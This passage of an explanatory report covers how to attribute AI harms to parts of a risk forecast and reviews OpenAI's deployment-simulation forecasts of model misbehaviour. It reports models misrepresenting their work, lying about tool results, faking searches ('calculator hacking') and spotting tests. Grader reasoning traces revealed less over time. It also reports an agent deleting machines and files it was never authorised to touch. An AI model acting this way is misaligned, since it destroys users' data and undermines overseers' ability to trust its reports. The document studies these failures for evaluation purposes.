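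The shares can also depend on the order of the questions. Suppose the company expected 10% of all wrong doses to lead to a hospital stay, and a quarter of those stays to involve infants. This is consistent with the figures in the table, because 0.1 × 0.25 and 0.05 × 0.5 both equal 0.025. But if the company asks about severity before context, severity gets 3.32 bits and context gets 2.00. The total for the two is the same, but severity now looks like the main problem. A company should therefore fix the order in advance, or calculate the shares in every order and report how much they vary.

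As with the logarithmic score, the penalty is infinite for a hazard to which the company assigned zero probability. The company can avoid this by reserving some probability for "something else". If it reserves 2%, an unlisted hazard would score 5.6 bits, which is large but still comparable with the other components.

### Replacing one prediction at a time

Banks face a similar problem when loan losses differ from their forecasts. The expected loss on a loan is the amount outstanding, times the probability of default, times the share the bank will lose if the borrower defaults. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, describe a common way of dividing the gap, called walk analysis. Analysts start from the forecast, replace one predicted figure at a time with the observed one, and assign each change in the total to the figure just replaced.

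The same method works for AI harm. Suppose a company expects people to use its bookkeeping agent 1,000,000 times in a month, with one deletion of records per million uses and a loss of $100 per deletion. The expected loss is $100. People actually use the agent 4,000,000 times, with five deletions per million uses and a loss of $300 per deletion. The actual loss is $6,000, so the company has to explain a gap of $5,900.

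If the company corrects the error in the number of uses first, the total rises from $100 to $400, so that error accounts for $300. If it corrects the same error last, the total rises from $1,500 to $6,000, so the error accounts for $4,500. The second figure is larger because the company has already corrected the rate and the loss per event, so each extra use adds fifteen times as much expected harm.

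| Order of correction | Uses | Rate | Loss per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses, rate, loss | $300 | $1,600 | $4,000 |
| Uses, loss, rate | $300 | $4,800 | $800 |
| Rate, uses, loss | $1,500 | $400 | $4,000 |
| Rate, loss, uses | $4,500 | $400 | $1,000 |
| Loss, uses, rate | $900 | $4,800 | $200 |
| Loss, rate, uses | $4,500 | $1,200 | $200 |
| **Average** | **$2,000** | **$2,200** | **$1,700** |

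Every row adds up to $5,900, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one order. A company that wanted to blame unexpected popularity could put uses last, and a critic who wanted to blame poor testing could put the rate last. When a forecast is too high, a component instead gets a larger share if analysts correct it first. In an example from Mei and Lin, a firm overestimates both its price and its sales volume, and price gets $16 of the $22 gap if corrected first but only $10 if corrected second.

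The averages in the bottom row are known as Shapley values, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them in 1953 as a way to share out the proceeds of cooperation. If *k* is the number of components, the share of component *i* is

φᵢ = (1/k!) Σ (total after correcting i − total before correcting i)

where the sum runs over all k! orders. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends the same average for comparing two runs of a bank's forecast. As *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) explains, averaging over orders was originally a rule of thumb, but it can also be derived from the principles behind the Shapley value. Under those principles, the shares add up to the whole gap, components that play identical roles get identical shares, and a component that makes no difference gets nothing. Five components have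 120 possible orders, but the company only has to calculate the total for 32 combinations of predicted and observed figures.

Logarithms offer another way to avoid the dependence on order. The total grew by a factor of 60, which is 4 × 5 × 3, and the logarithms of those three factors add up to the logarithm of 60. Each component therefore gets its share of the logarithm:

share of uses = $5,900 × ln 4 ÷ ln 60 ≈ $1,998

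About $2,319 goes to the rate and about $1,583 to the loss per event, which is close to the Shapley result. The method fails if an observed figure is zero, because zero has no logarithm, so Mei and Lin substitute a tiny positive number. The Shapley method works with zeros and also when the components don't simply multiply.

Neither method can test a component that nobody has observed. A bank learns how much it loses in a default only when a borrower defaults, so Mei and Lin set the observed loss equal to the predicted loss for loans that don't default. This attributes none of the error on those loans to the severity estimate, but the estimate remains untested on them. Likewise, the severity estimate for an AI hazard remains untested until the hazard causes harm.

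### What one event shows about a probability

The bookkeeping company's forecast implied four deletions in 4,000,000 uses, but there were 20. If the forecast had been right, the chance of 20 or more would have been about one in 100 million, so the company can be confident that its estimate of the rate was wrong. A company usually can't be confident of this after a single event.

Suppose the forecast implies an average of one event in the first month. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of at least one event is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, so an event is more likely than not even if the forecast is right. The chance of five or more is only about 0.4%, so five events would be strong evidence that the forecast rate was too low, provided they were independent and not all caused by one trick that spread among users.

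A critic might argue that the company should have expected five events rather than one. The chance of at least one event is 99% under the critic's estimate and 63% under the company's, so learning that an event has occurred favours the critic's estimate by a factor of only 1.6. If the company can show that there was exactly one event, the evidence favours its forecast by about eleven to one. An outsider who has read about one incident usually knows only that there was at least one.

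A single event is much more informative when the forecast made it very unlikely. If the company had expected 0.01 events, the chance of at least one would have been about 1%, and an event would favour a rival forecast of one expected event by a factor of 64. But this assumes the critic chose the hazard before knowing what would happen. If a system card lists 100 independent hazards and correctly gives each a 1% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one will occur.

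Even with a full count, one event leaves a wide range of possible rates. After one event in a million uses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 events per million.

### When the forecast was right and the developer accepted the risk

Sometimes none of the components is wrong. In the risk assessment method of Wisakanto and colleagues, people make a separate decision by weighing the assessors' estimates against acceptance criteria and other evidence. Suppose the dose-chatbot company predicted 10 overdoses per million answers, judged that acceptable because the chatbot would prevent more overdoses than it caused, and then observed 10 per million. Better forecasting would not have prevented those overdoses. If the company now thinks them unacceptable, it has to accept less risk next time or add safeguards. The case in which OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files can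 be read the same way.

To identify an accepted risk, a reviewer needs the estimate, the limit and the release decision, all dated before the harm. The reviewer can then ask whether the company would have released the model if it had known the true rate. The answers below assume that the company's limit was 20 overdoses per million.

| Forecast | Observed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Nothing in the forecast; the company accepted this risk |
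| 10 | 15 | The forecast was too low, but the decision would have been the same |
| 10 | 50 | The forecast was too low, and a correct one would have stopped the release |
| 30 | 30 | The forecast was right, but the company ignored its own limit |

Without a number and a limit, the reviewer cannot tell these cases apart.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

Reviewers who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Fischhoff tested this on students in Israel in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975). The students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some read only the description. Others also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and in most groups that sentence was false.

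In one version, students who read only the description gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57%. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and roughly doubled the odds. The report increased the odds more for outcomes that had seemed less likely.

Trying to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't been told. When students guessed what uninformed students had answered, the gap was 8.7 points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after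 early defeats. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a chatbot's answer led to an infant being poisoned may give a line in the system card about children more weight than it seemed to deserve at release.

The replication database behind FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of the study and two failures. The successful one, with 890 participants, found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias*, one of the failures, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil. In Fischhoff's experiments, students who didn't know the outcome gave the possible outcomes average probabilities between 6% and 44%, so the results don't show how large the bias would be for a one-in-a-million harm.

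Experiments with professionals are closer to the work of an incident reviewer. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, asked 191 Dutch physicians to judge the care in four emergency cases. They randomly told each physician that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. In a case of abdominal pain, 88% of physicians told of a good outcome called the care adequate, as did 84% of those told no outcome, but only 44% of those told of a bad one. Physicians told of a bad outcome also estimated that it had been more likely, at 32% compared with 15% among those told no outcome. In a headache case with excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. Knowing the outcome may therefore bias reviewers most when the quality of the original work is debatable,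 as it often is with AI risk assessments.

Reviewers can also judge a decision by its result even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students about a physician who recommended a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found larger effects, of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The bias appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

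Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can be fair evidence against a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Outsiders are in that position when a developer keeps its assessment secret. Once they can read the developer's estimates and reasons, they should give the outcome less weight when judging the decision, although it is still evidence about whether the estimates were accurate.

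### The bias from studying only harmful cases

People rarely investigate decisions that turned out well. Suppose developers estimate a 1% chance of some harm in each of 1,000 system cards, and the harm follows in 10 cases. The forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but someone who reads only those 10 cards will see only harms that were rated unlikely and then happened.

Reviewing only harmful cases can also lead reviewers to the wrong cause. Suppose eight of ten harmful deployments had no human checking the model's work. If 80% of harmless deployments also had no human check, these figures give no reason to blame the missing check. Plaum and colleagues describe a related problem in hospitals, where poor care goes unnoticed when it happens to end well. Similarly, an AI developer may have misjudged a risk and been lucky.

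The remedy is to ask the same questions about some harmless releases and near misses too. This matters most for probability and context, which depend on comparisons.

### Frozen predictions, blind coding and a second coder

Warning reviewers about hindsight bias is unlikely to work. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on the field, concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct their earlier perspective might reduce the bias. The most direct way to do this is for the developer to store a dated copy of its assessment before release, including its numbers, definitions and assumptions. Reviewers then work from that copy, even if the developer later edits its system card.

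Reviewers can't rely on the forecasters' memories instead. In another study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

A further step is blind coding, in which one person reads the frozen assessment without knowing what happened and records its prediction for each of the five components. A second person, who hasn't read the assessment, records the facts of the incident. A reviewer then compares the two records. It may be impossible to find a coder who hasn't heard of a famous incident. The organisers can remove the model's name and mix in assessments of models that caused no known harm, but some coders will still guess which model caused the incident.

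Coders may disagree even if they don't know the outcome. Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino (2016, *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*) asked physicians with a special interest in diagnosis which cognitive biases had affected the reasoning in eight ambiguous cases. The physicians didn't agree on which biases were present, and they reported twice as many when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis. At least two people should therefore code each assessment separately, and the review should report how well they agreed.

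The percentage of matching answers can be misleading, because coders who give mostly the same answer will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each judge 100 predictions and call 20 of them wrong. They agree that 12 are wrong and 72 are right, so they match on 84%. They would match on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% by chance. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A high kappa would show that the coders applied the categories consistently, but they could still share the same bias, so using a second coder does not replace blinding.

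### Accidents with no single failed part

Some safety engineers object to dividing a harm among components at all. Leveson (2004) argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that many modern accidents arise from interactions between parts that each work as their designers intended. Her examples include the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander, where the mistake was in the design of the system as a whole.

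Leveson also argues that the choice of a "root cause" depends on where the investigator stops looking. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot tried to select a radio beacon called Rozo by typing "R" into the flight computer. The chart used R for Rozo, but the computer used it for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the wrong entry, ranging from the crew's failure to check it to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each is plausible and logically complete, and preventing similar crashes requires attention to all of them.

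The objection applies less directly to forecasts than to machines. Even if every part of a system worked as designed, a forecast can be wrong about a hazard caused by their interaction, and a reviewer can check whether the developer listed that interaction. But the components of a forecast can interact too. Suppose the company correctly predicts that 10% of the dose chatbot's conversations will be with parents of infants and that 10% of all conversations will be long. It assumes that the two are unrelated, so it expects 1% to be both. But worried parents ask many follow-up questions, and 5% are both. If only long conversations with parents are dangerous, there will be five times as much harm as expected, even though both 10% figures were right. The error is the assumption that context and trajectory are unrelated, and there is no reason to assign it to one component rather than the other.

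Epidemiologists point out that several causes can each be responsible for the same harm. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people per year.

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate would fall from 12 to 3 if they had not smoked, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. It would fall from 12 to 4 if they had not drunk, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some cases needed both causes, so preventing either one would have prevented them. Rothman and Greenland say the sum of such percentages has no upper limit. They also describe chickens that develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn, and see no reasonable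 way to divide the result between the two causes.

Shapley averaging produces such portions anyway. Of the 11 extra cases among people who smoke and drink, it assigns 6 to smoking and 5 to alcohol. This divides the total consistently, but it would mislead anyone deciding what to fix, because preventing smoking would remove 9 cases. Similarly, for the bookkeeping agent, the Shapley share of the rate is $2,200, but the loss would have been $4,800 lower if the rate alone had been as low as predicted. The corresponding savings are $4,500 for uses and $4,000 for loss per event. These savings are more useful than the Shapley shares for choosing repairs, though they overlap and so add up to more than the $5,900 gap.

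The overlap also means that a developer can prevent a harm without understanding its every cause. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on system safety, notes that engineers usually can't predict every accident in a complex system but can prevent whole classes of accidents by analysing the hazards. If the dose chatbot reliably refused all questions about infants' doses, it would remove the danger in long conversations with parents, even if nobody had noticed that combination.

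Leveson's point about where to stop still applies to the reasons behind a bad forecast. A reviewer can establish that the company underestimated infants' share of serious cases, but the cause may be a rushed test schedule or managers who ignored warnings. Cost-cutting had weakened so many safeguards before the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, India, that in Leveson's view something else would have triggered it if one maintenance error had not. A developer in a similar state could correct its estimate for infants and then make the same kind of mistake about another group of users.

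## OpenAI's forecasts of how often its models misbehave

Estimating how much each component of a risk assessment contributed to a harm requires numerical forecasts. OpenAI has begun producing some for ChatGPT using a method called deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes the method and tests it on OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

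### How deployment simulation works

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the team's list.
4. For each kind on the list, an AI grader with fixed instructions labels every reply. The share it flags is the forecast.
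5. After release, the same grader labels replies from real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 replies for harassment, the forecast is about 20 per 100,000. To avoid the infinite penalty for a forecast of zero, the team adds half a case to every count, so a behaviour that never appears in 100,000 replies gets a forecast of 0.5 per 100,000.

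OpenAI's older tests, called Challenging Prompts, use real conversations that earlier models handled badly. They are useful for stress-testing, but models fail far more often on them than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the challenging prompts on graphic violence, while the grader flagged only 13.7 per 100,000 of its real replies for the same problem.

Simulated conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as a test, which matters because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified real and simulated conversations as tests at the same rate, about 5% of each. It classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests, such as exam questions and coding benchmarks, as tests.

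The team checks whether its list of misbehaviours was complete, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rate was to the actual one. It also measures how much of the error came from changes in users' conversations. The table matches these checks to the five components of a risk forecast.

| Component | What OpenAI checks |
|---|---|
| Hazard type | Whether an audit after release finds misbehaviour missing from the list |
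| Context | Whether the old conversations resemble those people have with the new model |
| Probability | The direction and size of each change in rate |
| Severity | Nothing: every flagged reply counts equally |
| Trajectory | Only the change from one model to the next, soon after launch |

The probability check only tests forecasts of how often the models give bad replies. Someone who gets a bad reply about self-harm may ignore it, so a forecast of harm would also need an estimate of how often such replies hurt people.

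The method also reveals little about how risk grows within a conversation. The older model wrote all the earlier replies, so the simulation cannot show a new model gradually giving in to a user over fifty messages. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

### The test on GPT-5.4

The study covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. It made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

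The team made its main GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but did not finish them before launch. It registered a first set on March 6, 2026, improved the simulation after the launch, and registered a revised set on April 20. On April 21 it first looked at the outcomes, which covered the second and third weeks after launch. It then found errors in both baselines. Correcting them made deployment simulation look worse, and the team reported the corrected results.

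For harmful content, deployment simulation predicted the direction of change better than the older test, Challenging Prompts. Only 13 changes were by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was right about 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts about 7 (54%), but only four of the 13 came from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed. Three of those were about extremism, where Challenging Prompts had recorded no failures by any of the models and so could not predict a change. Across all 27 comparable changes, including small ones, the simulation was right about 20 and Challenging Prompts about 16.

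Predicting the actual rates was harder. A typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10, for example, the forecast might have been 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
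|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To compare methods, Williams and colleagues used a version of the logarithmic score. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* real replies, then

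score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

and lower is better. They compared the simulation with estimates based on Challenging Prompts, which exist for nine of the 20 categories, and with a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The p-values below show how often a result at least this favourable to the simulation would arise by chance if neither method were better.

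| Forecasts | Against Challenging Prompts | Against the previous model's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | p = 0.13 | p = 0.64 |
| Revised, before seeing outcomes | p = 0.006 | p = 0.20 |
| Revised, with corrected baselines | p = 0.047 | p = 0.66 |

The win over Challenging Prompts is tentative because the team made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes, and it warns against treating the 0.047 as confirmation. People deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 could have used only the first set of forecasts, which did not clearly beat either alternative.

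The previous model's rates were a tougher baseline, and the simulation was no more accurate than they were overall. It would have been more accurate without two bad misses, on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. But much of its advantage elsewhere came from one very good forecast, on lying about tools. With only 20 categories, a few large errors or successes can decide the comparison.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. That comparison favors the simulation, because repeating the old rate is bound to do badly where the rate changed a lot, and nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. For the other nine categories, the simulation was closer in only three. However, repeating the old rate can never predict an increase, and the simulation predicted almost exactly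 how much lying about tools would rise with GPT-5.4, where it more than tripled.

### Telling a bad simulation from a change in conversations

A forecast can miss because the simulation was unrealistic or because people started having different conversations. To separate these errors, the team ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. This gives three rates:

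- A: GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations (the forecast)
- B: GPT-5.4 simulated on its own conversations
- C: GPT-5.4 in real use

A and B differ only in the conversations, while B and C differ only in the environment in which the model ran. The total error is the product of the two:

A ÷ C = (A ÷ B) × (B ÷ C)

Suppose A is 20, B is 10 and C is 40. The change in conversations made the forecast too high by a factor of two, and the unrealistic environment made it too low by a factor of four, so overall it was too low by a factor of two. Because the errors partly cancelled out, someone who saw only the forecast and the outcome would underestimate both problems.

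For GPT-5.4, the worst errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The context part of the forecast was therefore fairly accurate, but only across releases that people used in similar ways. Williams and colleagues caution that the results don't show how well the method would work after a major change in what a model can do.

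Conversations also change while a model is in use. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within a single deployment than it changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this. The team concludes that it should probably sample only the most recent conversations. Because rates vary this way, a forecast that is accurate in week three could be wrong by week ten, and the GPT-5.4 test stopped after week three.

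### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", OpenAI's name for a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. In 700,000 replies, those rates give about 12 and 246 cases, a difference far too large to be chance. The team expected the rate to fall 85% from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but it more than tripled. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of 3.2.

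OpenAI mainly misjudged the hazard's probability, because it measured the rate under unrealistic conditions. The team had already listed the hazard, so searching more widely for hazards would not have prevented the error. Changes in conversations can account for a factor of at most about 2.5, so newer conversations would have helped only a little. That leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT, a difference it has since corrected.

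In GPT-5.1, by contrast, calculator hacking was a new hazard. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught it before that model's release. They treat this as limited evidence because it is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. After GPT-5.4 came out, an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. They calculate that any new kind must have been rarer than about 1 in 35,000 replies, because at that rate it would probably have appeared at least ten times in the sample. This assumes that the audit always catches misbehaviour that appears ten or more times.

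Even with the right software, tools will remain a problem because their results depend on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the team is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. In a trial on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. An AI judge then saw a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the model had it, which is about what guessing would produce.

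### Forecasts by outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the chats. Williams and colleagues had newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations, and used the results to forecast how often the models would misbehave. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

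*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is too imprecise to show whether a rate has doubled, but good enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one. WildChat also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to the real one, even though the original conversations predate that model.

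Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six categories connected with tool use or long tasks than for the rest. This is probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. In about two-thirds of the sample, the user had sent no more than two messages. So outsiders can make useful forecasts about ordinary conversation, but they have much less evidence for forecasting the behavior of agents, which can do more direct damage.

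Outsiders also can't usually read the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering. Hiding the trace from the grader raised the average error for dishonest behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Errors grew much more for concealed uncertainty, about threefold, because it is hard to tell that an answer conceals uncertainty without seeing that uncertainty in the trace.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but both judges could share the same bias. They also had no real rates for other companies' models to compare their results with. An outsider can make a forecast from public data but needs the developer's figures to check it.

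### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case, so finding none would be weak evidence that the model was safe.

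They suggest deliberately oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it. If the conversations fall into groups, the overall rate is

r = Σ wₕ × rₕ

where wₕ is group *h*'s share of all conversations and rₕ is the failure rate within it. Suppose all the catastrophic failures happen in the riskiest 1% of conversations. The rate within that group is then 1 in 100,000, and a simulation of 1 million conversations from it should contain about ten failures. Multiplying the result by 0.01 gives the correct overall rate of 1 in 10 million. The same amount of computing that would probably have found nothing now gives a usable estimate.

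The estimate depends on how the team chooses the groups. If some failures happen in conversations that looked harmless, the team will miss them and its estimate will be too low. Williams and colleagues cite studies on this problem, including *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025) and *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions* (2026). They also warn that no way of sampling old conversations will reveal a danger that arises only because the new model has abilities its predecessors lacked. To find such dangers, developers still need people who deliberately try to make the model fail.

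### The GPT-5.6 forecasts and the missing check on GPT-5.5

OpenAI made new forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in a family it released in July 2026. They appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the company based them on conversations with GPT-5.5. It expected roughly the same amount of harmful content overall as with GPT-5.5. The changes it considered statistically significant were these:

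| Misbehaviour | Predicted change from GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | Up 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies |
| Harmful replies about mental health | Down about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% |
| Concealed uncertainty | Down 10% |
| Misrepresenting completed work | Down about 30% |

OpenAI also predicted 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking did not appear in the simulation, and the audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI described the rate of sexual content as low, as it did for coding agents in the same system card, but this time it gave a figure of about 1 reply in 1,400, which someone with access to the logs could check.

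Some of the changes may be noise. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many categories. Even if nothing had changed, about one category in ten could have been counted as significant.

OpenAI calculated the changes by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. If the simulation misses half of all cases for both models, the predicted percentage change will still be right. The errors don't cancel out if the simulation is less realistic for one model than for the other. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the typical error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for dishonest behaviour. Several of the errors for dishonest behaviour were too large to be noise.

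OpenAI had also estimated rates of harmful content before releasing GPT-5.5, and by July it should have been able to check them against real use, but it did not. The company said it had changed its simulation too much for a fair comparison to be feasible, and promised to prioritize such checks in future. Some of the Italian earthquake forecasts had a similar mismatch in measurement. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi welcomed the greater attention to ordinary use but complained that changes in method make many results impossible to compare with earlier ones.

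OpenAI could have improved its simulation for new forecasts and still scored the old ones if it had kept the original grader and definitions. The method's last step requires only that the team apply these to real conversations after release. Without such a check, nobody can tell whether the errors found with GPT-5.4 had become smaller by the time of GPT-5.5.

In the safety and alignment chapters of its next major system card, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast only how the model would behave when the company's own employees used it for coding. Those chapters don't forecast rates for ChatGPT or compare the GPT-5.6 forecasts with what happened later.

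The coding simulation also gave a reason to doubt that models will keep treating simulated conversations as real. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. Astra's advantage over Sol remained after excluding tasks in which either model showed this awareness, but a model can suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

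### Errors that affect the forecast and the outcome equally

Because the same AI grader labels the replies before and after release, its mistakes can cancel out in the comparison. Suppose the true rate of some misbehaviour is 100 per 100,000 in both the simulation and real use, and the grader detects only half the cases. The forecast and the measured outcome will both be 50 per 100,000, so the forecast will look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high.

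False alarms distort the measured rate most when the behaviour is rare. If 5 replies in 100,000 are bad and the grader wrongly flags another 5, the measured rate is double the true one. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but it acknowledges that the grader for fabricated facts is less precise than the others. People could measure these errors by labelling a random sample of the flagged and unflagged replies.

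The grader may also become less reliable with newer models. To detect dishonest behaviour, it relies partly on the model's reasoning trace, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's traces were less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal its misbehaviour. If the number of flags falls from one model to the next, the new model may be behaving better, or its traces may only be showing less of its misbehaviour.

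Missing conversations cause a similar problem. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products. They excluded the same conversations from the measurements after release, so a close match between forecast and measurement shows only that the forecast was right for the conversations they included. Someone planning a crime might well choose a Temporary Chat or refuse to share data, and the model's misbehaviour in those conversations would not appear in the forecast or the measurements.

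## GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted files

OpenAI's forecasts for its coding agents are vaguer than its forecasts for ChatGPT, and an incident in July 2026 tested one of them. The company released GPT-5.6 Sol with a warning that the model sometimes took destructive actions nobody had asked for. A day later, the model deleted most of the files in a user's home directory.

### What OpenAI predicted

Before the harm occurred, OpenAI published a warning about coding agents such as its Codex, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on June 26, when a small group of trusted partners got access to the model. Сизов (2026), in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, quotes the passage on destructive actions from that version. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9 and published the full system card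 the same day.

To make the forecast, OpenAI ran its deployment simulation for GPT-5.5 and Sol on coding tasks from its employees. An automated monitor rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 applies only to behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had not seen Sol do this.

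Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' real use showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI suspected that the increase came partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed their processes and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work.

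The card's text described the absolute rates as low but gave no numbers. It cautioned that results from employees did not directly measure safety outside the company, and advised people to supervise the agent, especially on long tasks.

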